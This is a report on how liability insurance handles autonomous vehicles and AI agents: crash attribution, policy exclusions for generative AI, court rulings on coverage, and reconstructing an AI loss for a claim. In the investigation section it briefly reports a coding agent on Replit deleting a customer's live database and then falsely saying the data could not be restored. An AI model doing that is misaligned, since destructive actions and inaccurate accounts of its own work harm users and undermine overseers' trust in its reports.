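The human benchmarks in both analyses exclude freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

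Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, an insurer that counted only claims and injury crashes would miss them, although they were serious enough for a regulator to act. It would also miss a sign that Waymo's cars can make the same mistake together, as cars running the same software might.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* addresses how to price liability when a car's operating conditions change. Under the credibility formula described earlier, an insurer might give 10 million freeway miles the same weight as its initial estimate. After 1 million freeway miles, the freeway record would then get only 9% of the weight, and the initial estimate would get the other 91%. A record of 270 million miles on city streets would be a poor basis for that estimate, because freeway crashes happen at much higher speeds.

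### Half price for miles driven by software

Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mainly through an app, has gone further with much weaker evidence. On 21 January 2026 it said it would cut its per-mile rate by about 50% whenever a customer's Tesla was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Bloomberg, *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use*, 2026). Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system.

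With the customer's permission, Lemonade reads data from the car through Tesla's Fleet API, an interface for outside companies. The data show which miles the car drove with FSD engaged, and Lemonade applies the lower rate to those miles, so the driver doesn't have to report them. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that the readings are second-by-second and that Lemonade also considers the software version and sensor data. *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) reports that customers at the Colorado launch needed Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer and a recent software version.

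The saving on the whole bill is less than 50%. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* explains that Lemonade's pay-per-mile customers pay a fixed base rate plus a few cents a mile. With a base rate of $60 a month and a mileage rate of 6 cents, for example, someone who drives 1,000 miles in a month would pay $120. If FSD drove 700 of those miles at half the mileage rate, the bill would fall to $99, a saving of 17.5%.

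Lemonade justifies the discount by saying Tesla's data show that FSD miles are "twice as safe" as manual ones. It cut the price by as much as the manufacturer's claim implies, without allowing for uncertainty in that claim. Tesla sells FSD and gains when insurance makes it cheaper to use.

Tesla's own insurance business is more cautious, offering at most 10% off, and only on certain coverages, according to Electrek. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* explains that the discount grows as customers use FSD more and reaches its maximum once FSD drives half their miles. Electrek calls Lemonade's discount five times as large, but that compares a cut in the mileage rate with a cut in premiums. In the example, Lemonade's customer saves 17.5% and Tesla's saves at most 10%. Tesla, which has the best access to the data and also pays the claims, still offers the smaller discount.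 It may have reasons other than caution, such as already rewarding careful driving through its "Safety Score".

Comparing crash rates for FSD miles and manual miles can easily mislead, because the two may be driven on different roads. Suppose that software and people are equally good drivers, with one crash per million miles on freeways and three on city streets. If 80% of FSD miles and 20% of manual miles are on freeways, FSD will have 1.4 crashes per million miles and people 2.6, so the software will look almost twice as safe.

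Lemonade could still be right to charge less for those miles, because they are less risky. But the discount becomes a problem if it changes how people drive. For example, a customer who turns on FSD in city traffic to save money adds riskier miles to the discounted group. IIHS warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous, which wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

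Lemonade launched the product in Arizona and Oregon, extended it to Colorado in June 2026, and in October added Teslas with the older Hardware 3 computer, which run a version called FSD V14 Lite (Lemonade, 2026). Safety data from the full version may not apply to the lighter one. Cueto (2026) reported in *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* that premiums had grown 34% to $1.55 billion while the company's loss ratio was rising. That ratio also covers homes, pets and ordinary cars, so it cannot show whether the FSD discount is too generous. Lemonade could settle the question by publishing claims per million miles for each driving mode, separated by type of road.

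### Deciding who was driving

To calculate those rates, Lemonade would have to assign each crash to the person or the software. This is harder than assigning miles because drivers often grab the wheel just before an impact. Suppose people and FSD each drive 20 million miles, and the cars' records show 40 crashes with a person in control at the moment of impact and 20 with FSD. FSD's crash rate would appear to be 50% lower. But if 8 of the 40 drivers had taken over from FSD a few seconds earlier, a fairer count would be 32 crashes for people and 28 for FSD, and FSD's rate would be only 12.5% lower.

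Sources use different rules for crashes in which a person took over from the automated system before impact. Tesla's safety report attributes a crash to its system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The federal reporting order for automated vehicles uses 30 seconds, but only to decide which crashes companies must report. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as automated if a supervisor had taken over to avoid it, but excluded cases in which a person had been driving for longer. They found 107 of these excluded cases among 977 incidents, and had to identify them from written descriptions that companies had often partly redacted. They recommend that the federal reports state who or what was driving immediately before impact.

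Cars can record precisely when their software was driving. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or is overridden. With that log, an investigator can distinguish a driver who ignored a ten-second warning from one who had half a second to react. A log held only by the manufacturer is less useful to an insurer, since the manufacturer may have to pay if the software was at fault.

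Even a perfect log of who was driving would not be enough to determine who was to blame for a crash. A Tesla driver has to supervise FSD, so the driver may be negligent even if the software was steering. Blame is also hard to assign in driverless taxi crashes, because remote staff may guide the car or control it directly, and the federal data do not distinguish between the two.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people harmed. Victims do not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.

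Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist, whose damages come to £200,000. The insurer pays the cyclist first. If it later proves that a software fault caused the injury and recovers £150,000 from the manufacturer, the accident costs it £50,000 plus legal fees. If it cannot prove the fault, it bears the full £200,000. An insurer therefore has to set premiums to cover all the harm the car may cause, minus what it expects to recover. Good vehicle records make faults easier to prove, so they should eventually lower premiums.

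The records also matter to the person in the driver's seat. If that person was driving carelessly, the same insurer would normally pay the cyclist, but the driver cannot claim for their own injuries. If the car was driving itself, they usually can, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it do so when it was not appropriate. The insurer may also refuse an owner's own claim if the accident happened because the owner had not installed an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

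These rules apply only to vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves, so a system that needs constant supervision, like FSD, does not qualify. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up the process for authorising self-driving vehicles. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### What carries over to office agents

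An insurer of office software agents could copy this method by counting conversations or completed tasks instead of miles, provided the tasks are similar. Miles also vary in risk, as the gap between freeways and city streets shows, but tasks can vary more, since the same agent may summarise a memo and then transfer $50,000. Counting works better for an agent that only handles refunds, and better still if the insurer counts refunds by size.

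Losses from AI agents' mistakes are harder to standardise than losses from car crashes. Car insurers know from millions of claims what a broken bumper or a broken leg costs. The cost of a wrong refund is obvious, but an email sent to the wrong person may cost nothing or lose a client. Car crashes are also usually noticed at once, while an agent's mistake in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months, so an insurer that sees few claims in the first year cannot assume that there were few errors.

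Most office work has no human baseline because few firms record how often their staff make the mistakes an AI agent might make. To create one, a bank might give the same 10,000 refund requests to its clerks and its agent, then have reviewers grade the results without knowing which were which. The insurer could then take the price it already charges to cover human error and adjust it for the agent. The San Francisco problem would recur if the bank tested the agent on easy requests but the claims over clerks' errors came from hard ones.

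Pooling data is also easier for cars. All the Waymos in a fleet run much the same software, so a mile driven by one is evidence about the others. Human drivers would produce 78 property claims over the miles covered in the Swiss Re study. An agent that makes one costly error per 10,000 conversations would need 780,000 conversations to make 78 such errors, which would take the firm in the earlier example almost four years. Ten similar firms could pool that many conversations in under five months, but only if their agents had much the same instructions, tools and data.

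Mandatory reporting may be the easiest condition to reproduce by law. No rule like the federal crash order covers an office agent's ordinary mistakes. The order's main flaw is that it requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate a crash rate. Zoox, a competitor, had 10 crashes that the IIHS researchers judged serious enough to report to the police, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a good record. A register of AI errors would have the same flaw unless firms also reported how many tasks their agents had completed.

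## Policy wording that depends on whether AI caused the loss

If a policy covers or excludes losses from AI, the insurer and the policyholder may have to settle whether AI caused the loss before the insurer pays anything. When a self-driving car injures someone in Britain, its insurer has to pay first and can argue about the software afterwards, but most business insurance has no such rule.

### Matching a claim to a policy

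Suppose an employee of a logistics consultancy asks a chatbot to draft a memo for a client, rewrites parts of it and sends it. The memo includes a customs rule that the chatbot invented. The client follows the rule, has to pay a $300,000 penalty and sues the consultancy for negligence.

The consultancy first needs a policy that covers this loss under its insuring agreement, the part that sets out which losses the insurer will pay for. Its general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and invasion of privacy, but it doesn't cover a customs penalty. Its professional liability policy, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers clients' financial losses from negligent work, so the consultancy would claim under that policy. It then has to check the exclusions. American courts generally expect the policyholder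 to show that a loss fits the insuring agreement, and the insurer to show that an exclusion applies.

The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not on the technology. If an AI hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, the employer would claim under its employment practices policy. If staff paste the applicants' details into a public chatbot, the employer would claim under its cyber policy. Insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, so some AI losses may fall outside all of them.

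Liability insurers often promise to pay for the policyholder's legal defence as well as any damages. Whether they owe a defence depends mainly on what the plaintiff alleges, because the question comes up before the facts are proved. Cover for the defence can be worth more than cover for damages. If the consultancy spends $150,000 on lawyers and wins, there are no damages for the insurer to pay.

### The ISO endorsements

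The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, wrote the three generative AI exclusions that American insurers have been able to add to policies since 1 January 2026. Each exclusion is an endorsement, meaning an addition that changes a policy's terms. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces all three.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
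|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

None of these forms affects the customs claim, which general liability insurance would not have covered anyway. If the chatbot instead overstated how much weight a shelf can hold, and the shelf collapsed on one of the client's workers, CG 40 47 would exclude the injury. CG 40 48 would not, but many consultants' general liability policies already exclude professional advice. If the memo falsely accused a rival of smuggling, both forms would exclude the defamation claim. CG 35 08 matters more to manufacturers, such as one whose AI-written instructions lead a customer to misuse a machine.

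ISO defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition depends on what a system can do, so a language model used only to rank job applicants would count because it could also write text. ISO does not define "responses", and an insurer might argue that a spam filter gives a response when it classifies an email. An AI agent that runs on a language model already meets the definition. The separate exclusions for AI agents that Verisk was studying in July 2026 might therefore do more to prevent disputes than to remove cover.

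The forms exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that courts usually read loosely. In *Acceptance Insurance Co. v. Syufy Enterprises* (1999), a California appeals court held that it requires only "a minimal causal connection or incidental relationship". The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI is only one contributing factor, and the law firm Lathrop GPM thinks incidental use may be enough. Some connection is still required. It is clear if the chatbot supplied the shelf's limit, even though the employee edited the memo and sent it, but if the employee worked out the limit and the chatbot only corrected the spelling, the shelf would have collapsed anyway.

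Proximate cause is a stricter test. It identifies the cause that the law treats as responsible for a loss, often the dominant one or the one that set the others in motion. Under this test, a court could decide that the employee's failure to check the figure caused the injury and that the chatbot's mistake was only background. The law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* therefore advises policyholders to negotiate to remove phrases like "arising out of" from AI exclusions.

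### Losses with two causes

Courts disagree about whether an insurer must pay when a policy covers one cause of a loss and excludes another. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), the policyholder had filed down his pistol's trigger so that it fired at a light touch. As he drove over rough ground while hunting rabbits, the gun went off and wounded a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car, but the California Supreme Court held that it covered this injury because filing the trigger was negligent independently of the driving.

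The consultancy could not easily use that argument if its employee only failed to check the chatbot's figure, since without the figure there would have been nothing to check. It would have a better case if the employee had also told the client to skip an inspection that would have found a crack in the shelf, because that advice would be negligent whatever the chatbot wrote.

An English court might still side with the insurer. In *Wayne Tank v. Employers Liability* (1974), a factory burned down because a supplier had installed unsuitable plastic pipe and someone had left the heating on unattended. The supplier's policy excluded damage caused by its goods. The Court of Appeal held that when a loss has two about equally important causes and the policy excludes one of them, the insurer does not have to pay.

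These disputes are usually all or nothing. If the worker's injury costs $1 million, the insurer owes either the full amount, less any deductible, or nothing. The payment isn't scaled to the chatbot's part in the memo. Many property policies avoid the problem by excluding certain losses regardless of what else contributed to them. The ISO endorsements have no such clause, which leaves policyholders some room to argue for coverage.

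### Berkley's exclusion for alleged use

The American insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for professional liability, directors' and officers' (D&O) and fiduciary policies. It would apply directly to the customs claim. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a 2025 National Law Review article by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reproduces the text, which excludes any claim arising out of the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. The definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it probably covers credit scores and route planners.

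The exclusion would still apply if the consultancy's client sued over poor supervision instead of the memo, because another clause excludes claims over inadequate policies and training relating to AI. A further clause excludes claims over promises "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", which describes the Air Canada case almost exactly. The exclusion also applies to anyone's use of AI, so the consultancy could lose cover for a memo it wrote without AI if the client sued after an AI translation garbled it.

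Leung and colleagues coded Berkley's exclusion as removing cover for 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied, compared with 3 for the ISO forms. The gap is partly due to their caution in counting only threats that the ISO wording directly captures. They expect the ISO forms to exclude more threats in practice.

The word "alleged" matters most when the allegation is false. Suppose the employee wrote the whole customs memo without AI and misremembered the rule, but the client's lawyers assume a chatbot made it up and say so in their complaint. The claim then arises out of an alleged use of AI, so Berkley's wording would let the insurer refuse to pay for the defence. Proving the allegation false would not restore the cover, so the consultancy could win the case and still be $150,000 worse off.

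For the exclusion to apply, the claim must arise out of the alleged use of AI, so a complaint that mentions in passing that the consultancy used AI for its invoices should not be enough. CSIS therefore slightly overstates the exclusion's reach when it writes that a plaintiff need only assert AI involvement, "however weakly", for the insurer to invoke it. But Hunton's lawyers expect that insurers may in practice reduce the analysis to whether the claim mentions AI at all.

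The client has a reason to leave the chatbot out of its complaint, because the consultancy may be unable to pay $300,000 without insurance. Leaving it out might get the insurer to defend the consultancy for a while, but the exclusion applies to actual as well as alleged use, so the insurer could refuse to pay the damages once it learned how the employee wrote the memo.

Another insurer's policy, quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone, excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. This is narrower than Berkley's exclusion in one respect, since only the policyholder's own use counts, but it hardly requires any causal link between the AI and the loss. An insurer could argue that a claim over a mistake in a memo "involved" generative AI because a chatbot had corrected the memo's spelling, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the mistake.

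### A policy that covers AI errors

Testudo, an MGA backed by Lloyd's, began selling affirmative cover for generative AI in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, an association of American insurance agents, lists five kinds of loss that the policy covers. One is a third party's financial loss from negligent errors or misstatements "arising from AI outputs", which fits the customs claim. Two others are injuries and property damage from relying on AI outputs, which fit the collapsed shelf. The last two are claims for defamation or intellectual property infringement, and the accidental disclosure of protected data.

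The policy covers claims made while it is in force, so the consultancy would have to buy it before the client sued. The consultancy only uses a chatbot, so it is the kind of customer Testudo wants. Testudo said it would not yet insure developers or vendors of generative AI, including those that customise another company's model.

An insurer relying on an exclusion has to show that AI caused the loss, whereas under Testudo's policy the consultancy has to show it. If the consultancy held both Berkley's policy and Testudo's, it would want to blame the employee when writing to Berkley and the chatbot when writing to Testudo. Courts tend to read insuring agreements broadly and exclusions narrowly, which would help the consultancy in both disputes. They cannot do much about the false allegation, because Berkley's wording excludes a claim over the alleged use of AI, while Testudo's covers errors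 from AI outputs, and there were no AI outputs in that case. Unless Testudo's policy also covers alleged outputs, neither insurer would pay for the defence. A buyer could close this gap by asking for the words "actual or alleged" in both policies.

Big I describes the cover in general terms, and the contract may be narrower. Leung and colleagues give a similar warning about their own survey of AI insurance. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 combinations of threat and product, and 52.7% of those positions were claims of cover. The researchers treat that share as an upper limit because they relied on public descriptions, not the policies customers had signed.

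### How the complaints settled Meta's cover

A dispute over ordinary liability policies shows how much can depend on how plaintiffs word their complaints. Individuals have filed about 3,400 complaints against Meta alleging that Facebook and Instagram harmed children. School districts and local governments have filed about 1,700, and 43 states have also sued. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Superior Court ruled in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defence.

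The policies covered bodily injury caused by an "occurrence", which both sides took to mean an accident. Judge Sheldon Rennie, applying California law, compared the complaints with the policies without deciding what Meta had done. He found that the complaints alleged only deliberate conduct, because they described design choices meant to maximise engagement. He also found that they alleged no independent, unforeseen event that might have caused the harm. Meta argued that harmful posts by other people were such an event, but Rennie held that a platform built to deliver engaging content could be expected to deliver some that was harmful.

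Many of the plaintiffs had accused Meta of negligence, which sounds more like an accident, but Rennie based his decision on the conduct they described. He relied on cases in which policyholders had hired workers to cut trees on land they wrongly believed was theirs. The courts held that this was not an accident because the policyholders meant the workers to cut those trees, though it might have been one if a worker had dropped a chainsaw.

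This reasoning could hurt the consultancy even if its general liability policy had no AI exclusion. The employee meant to send the memo about the shelf and was mistaken only about its contents. The ruling also quotes a California precedent holding that even negligent misrepresentations are not accidents. Professional liability policies avoid this problem because they cover negligent errors whether or not those errors count as accidents.

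In March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in one of the cases. Meta asked Rennie to reconsider, and in May he refused. The Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) explains that a company can be negligent without causing an "accident" in the insurance sense. The trial evidence also came too late, because the duty to defend depends on the allegations and on what the insurer knew when the policyholder asked for a defence.

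Lawyers for policyholders dislike the decision. In Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), Tae Andrews said it continued a trend in Delaware of "hollowing out the duty-to-defend standard". Malone and O'Neill (2026) call it "potentially troubling" in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*. Their objection has some merit, because a plaintiff who wants to impress a jury will naturally describe the defendant's conduct as deliberate. A lawsuit alleging that a company designed its chatbot to keep lonely teenagers talking would closely resemble the complaints against Meta, while one alleging that the company overlooked a bug would be more like the dropped chainsaw.

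The ruling concerns the cost of Meta's defence and leaves open whether the insurers must pay any damages. Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court to review the ruling on 11 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reports that Google can argue in its home state for cover in similar lawsuits, rather than before the judge who ruled against Meta.

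The opinion also repeats a California rule that an insurer has to defend if cover depends on an unresolved dispute about the facts. This would help the consultancy under the ISO wording. If the client falsely alleges that a chatbot supplied the shelf's weight limit, the consultancy could tell its insurer that nobody used one, and that dispute might oblige the insurer to defend it. ISO's wording allows this argument because it does not mention alleged AI use. ISO did write "actual, alleged or threatened" in an assault exclusion it issued at the same time, so a policyholder could argue that it left "alleged" out of the AI forms on purpose. Under Berkley's wording there would be no factual dispute to resolve, because the allegation is enough to trigger the exclusion.

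### Filing, approval and use

Insurers in most American states need a regulator's permission to change their standard policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites an April report by The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

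That figure is a share of requests, so it does not mean 80% of insurers or policies exclude AI. A group whose five subsidiaries each filed in 40 states would account for 200 requests. An insurer may also get permission for an exclusion and not use it. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time", but says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. But filings miss some exclusions already in use, because surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks, generally do not need approval for their wording.

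Nobody seems to have counted how many policies contain the exclusions. Testudo's co-founder George Lewin-Smith, whose company gains customers when other insurers exclude AI, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately. In May 2026, The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* noted that not all insurers had adopted them. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM said in the same article that the answer might not be clear until firms renewed their policies, and that no leading court case had yet interpreted the exclusions.

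CSIS nevertheless writes that insurance is "regulating by withdrawal". It cites a Geneva Association table that matches 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But the Association published the table in October 2025, before the ISO forms took effect. Nobody would expect many of the combinations to be covered anyway, since a firm does not buy employment insurance to cover patent claims. The table helps identify gaps in cover, but it does not show how many are new.

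### Arguments for and against the exclusions

Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that insurers set premiums for the risks they have agreed to accept. If they cannot exclude a risk that nobody has priced, they may refuse to insure the consultancy at all. That would be worse than an exclusion, because the consultancy would also lose cover for mistakes unrelated to AI. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co adds, in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, that standard wording helps insurers define and price AI risks.

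Insurers can also point to a growing number of lawsuits. A widely quoted Gallagher study found that AI-related suits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, based on data that Carrier Management says came from Testudo. The percentage means little without the starting number, since it could describe a rise from 50 suits to 539 or from 500 to 5,390. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%, and general liability policies cover few of either. The increase is therefore a weaker reason to exclude AI from those policies than it first appears.

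PropertyCasualty360 presents the ISO forms as clarifying that general liability policies were never meant to cover generative AI, but it also says that adding a form will generally reduce coverage. Policyholders can cite the second statement to argue that policies without the forms provide some coverage. Lathrop GPM similarly argues that the rush to add exclusions suggests that policies without them may cover AI losses.

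The best objection to absolute exclusions is that they remove too much cover. The insurance writer Harrington replaces "artificial intelligence" with "computers" in Berkley's exclusion and points out that the policy would then be practically useless. AI is not yet as widespread as computers, but it is becoming so, and many firms already use software that meets Berkley's definition without thinking of it as AI. Jones Day suggests asking for exceptions for incidental use and for traditional risks such as negligence. An exception for negligence would restore most of the consultancy's cover, so an insurer that wanted the exclusion would probably refuse it. An exception for incidental use is more realistic, and would protect the employee who only used a chatbot to correct spelling. Haynes Boone says AI exclusions may be negotiable, but both it and Jones Day earn fees from advising policyholders,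 and a small consultancy has much less bargaining power than their usual clients.

An absolute exclusion also removes any insurance benefit from being careful. Even if the consultancy tested its chatbot, trained its staff and had a second person check every memo, it would have no more cover than a competitor that did none of this. An insurer that kept AI losses in the policy could charge the two firms different prices. CSIS reports that the British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and McMullin expects others to charge an extra premium instead of excluding the risk. But explicit AI cover does not always come with close scrutiny. Testudo promised its customers that they would face no "invasive, time-consuming audits".

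### The silent cyber precedent

Insurers have made a similar change for cyber losses. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, firms claimed for damage to their computers under property policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Leung and colleagues describe how Lloyd's of London responded by requiring insurers in its market to state whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. Lloyd's applied the rule to property policies first, in January 2020, and extended it to other kinds in stages.

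Lloyd's required insurers to state whether they covered or excluded the risk, and left the choice to them. The ISO endorsements are optional and only exclude AI. An American insurer that does not add one can leave AI unmentioned in its policy, and its customers may not find out whether they are covered until they claim. A rule like the one at Lloyd's would at least let the consultancy know before it sent the memo whether it needed to buy separate cover. CSIS wants state and federal officials to form a working group on AI exclusions before the current wording becomes entrenched, and that group could consider such a rule.

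The rule would be harder to apply to AI. With silent cyber, insurers mostly had to decide whether a cyber event had caused an ordinary loss. Leung and colleagues point out that AI can be the cause of a loss, a tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or part of the background. The chatbot that invented the customs rule was a cause, and one that corrected the spelling was background. If a fraudster used a chatbot to forge a memo from the consultancy, it would be a tool. Berkley's wording could exclude both the forgery and the invented rule, although the consultancy could have prevented only the invented rule by checking its own work. A policy that specified which of these roles counted would leave much less to dispute than one that included or excluded "AI".

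## Establishing the cause of a loss after the event

Even when a policy carefully describes the AI losses it covers, after a loss someone has to find out what the AI did. For example, an online travel agency might run its customer-service agent on a model rented from a provider. Over four days, the agent answers 20,000 questions about refunds and wrongly promises 1,000 refunds. The agency honours the promises at $800 each and loses $800,000. Its insurance covers the agency's own mistakes in building and running the agent, but excludes losses caused by a fault in the provider's model. The deductible is $10,000 per loss and the limit is $1 million.

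Trout and colleagues recommend an exclusion like this as the most workable way, for now, to keep one provider's failure from causing claims under thousands of policies. They also say insurers often cannot enforce it, because distinguishing a fault in the model from a mistake by the deployer requires records that many firms do not keep.

### The investigation, step by step

The agency first has to stop the errors without destroying the evidence. Restoring last week's version of the agent may overwrite the instructions and documents the faulty version was using. An investigator would want copies of these, along with the agent's conversations, the exact model version and the settings. Web pages the agent read also need copying, since their owners can change or delete them. Cyber insurers keep lawyers and forensic firms on call for this stage, but Trout and colleagues describe the equivalent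 services for AI as nascent.

The investigator then reconstructs individual conversations from the logs to find the earliest step that went wrong. In one conversation, a customer asked about a ticket, the agent searched the agency's files and retrieved a document, and the agent then promised a refund. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which sets out a way to reconstruct AI losses as insurance claims, draws on a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a customer's live database. The agent told the customer that the data could not be restored, but the customer was able to restore it.

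Next, the investigator reruns the same questions on the bare model, without the agency's software. The bare model does not contain the agency's fare rules, so it would fail even if nothing were faulty. The investigator therefore has to supply the correct rule, and can then add the agency's components one at a time. The table gives invented results for two possible causes.

| What the investigator runs 1,000 times | Wrong promises if an outdated document was the cause | Wrong promises if a model update was the cause |
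|---|---|---|
| Model, question and correct fare rule | 1% | 5% |
| The same, plus the agency's instructions | 1% | 5% |
| The same, but with the document the agent retrieved | 5% | 5% |

A thousand runs are enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, so the two patterns are easy to tell apart. But the right-hand column is evidence of an update only if someone knows that the model's error rate used to be 1%. If it had always been 5%, the agency chose a model that was not good enough for the job, which looks more like the agency's mistake. A test report from before the policy began would show what the earlier rate was.

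The investigator also checks whether the agency trained the model further on inaccurate data, or gave it instructions that pushed it towards pleasing customers. Researchers could in principle examine the model's internal workings too. Trout and colleagues doubt this will be practical soon, because the tools are immature and providers would have to reveal trade secrets.

The last step is to review the agency's decisions, as aviation investigators do with airlines. At its usual 1% error rate, the agent would have made about 50 wrong promises a day, but it made 250. An alert at the end of the first day would have limited the loss to $200,000, but nobody checked, so another $600,000 built up over the next three days.

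### Applying the exclusion

If the outdated document caused the errors, the agency made the mistake and the insurer owes $790,000. If the model update caused them, the exclusion applies and the insurer may owe nothing. The agency would reply that the policy covers its failure to monitor the agent, and that this failure caused three quarters of the loss. Whether that argument works depends on how close a connection the policy requires between the fault and the loss.

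For some losses, even perfect records don't establish how much each cause contributed. Suppose a model update and an instruction to keep customers happy would each have raised the error rate from 1% to 1.5% on its own, but together raised it to 5%, producing 1,000 errors. Undoing the update would have prevented 700 of those errors, and so would removing the instruction. Both changes therefore mattered, but the two figures add up to more than the total, so the policy would need a rule for dividing the loss between them.

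The exclusion that Trout and colleagues suggest would remove cover for losses from the model's hallucinations, which are a large part of what a buyer of AI insurance wants to cover. If an assessor measured a 1% error rate and the insurer charged for it, excluding those errors would leave the buyer paying for cover it does not have. A narrower exclusion that applied only when a provider's change affected many customers at once would still protect the insurer from the accumulation risk that justifies the exclusion. The insurer could check for such a change by comparing clients that use the same model.

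### Randomness, updates and missing logs

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. If the model makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 attempts, an investigator who reruns the question 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce a single error is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

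When there are many errors, an investigator can estimate how many a fault caused, but not which ones. The travel agency's agent would have made about 200 wrong promises in those four days anyway, so the new fault accounts for about 800 of the 1,000, though nobody can tell which 800. A court that asks whether the fault "more likely than not" caused a particular error would answer yes every time, and so would attribute all 1,000 errors to the fault.

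Updates are harder to deal with, because the investigator may be unable to rerun the system as it was at the time of the loss. A provider can retire a model or replace it under the same name. The provider's servers can also develop temporary faults while the model stays the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. A customer who reran a question after the repair would have found nothing wrong and might have blamed its own software. The provider holds the best evidence in such a case and has a reason not to volunteer it.

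Often nobody recorded what happened. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the insurer's warning that employees use public AI tools without approval or documentation. Agents can also make plausible mistakes while every monitor shows a healthy system. If the travel agency keeps its logs for 30 days and notices a mistake only after 45, the relevant logs will already have been deleted.

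Since the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, missing logs tend to help the policyholder. A firm that records nothing could fare better than a careful competitor whose logs point to the provider. Insurers can prevent this by making logging a condition of cover, as Trout and colleagues propose. They add that few claims will be large enough to justify the full investigation. Nobody would commission a $60,000 investigation for a $20,000 loss, and the parties would probably settle without knowing the cause.

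### Who bears the loss once the cause is known

The travel agency's customers have a claim against the agency, whatever went wrong inside the model. The agency could not pass responsibility to the model, just as Air Canada could not pass it to its chatbot. Gallagher Re found that those who deploy other companies' AI tools bear most of the risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026).

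A victim who sues the provider usually has to show that it was careless or that its product was defective. Many legal scholars think AI's opacity will normally make this infeasible, and conclude that companies selling AI commercially should be strictly liable, meaning they pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove fault. The law professor Mark Geistfeld disagrees with their reasoning, arguing in the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which LexBlog reproduces, that the standard theory "decisively biases the analysis" in favour of strict liability.

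The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce after the sale.

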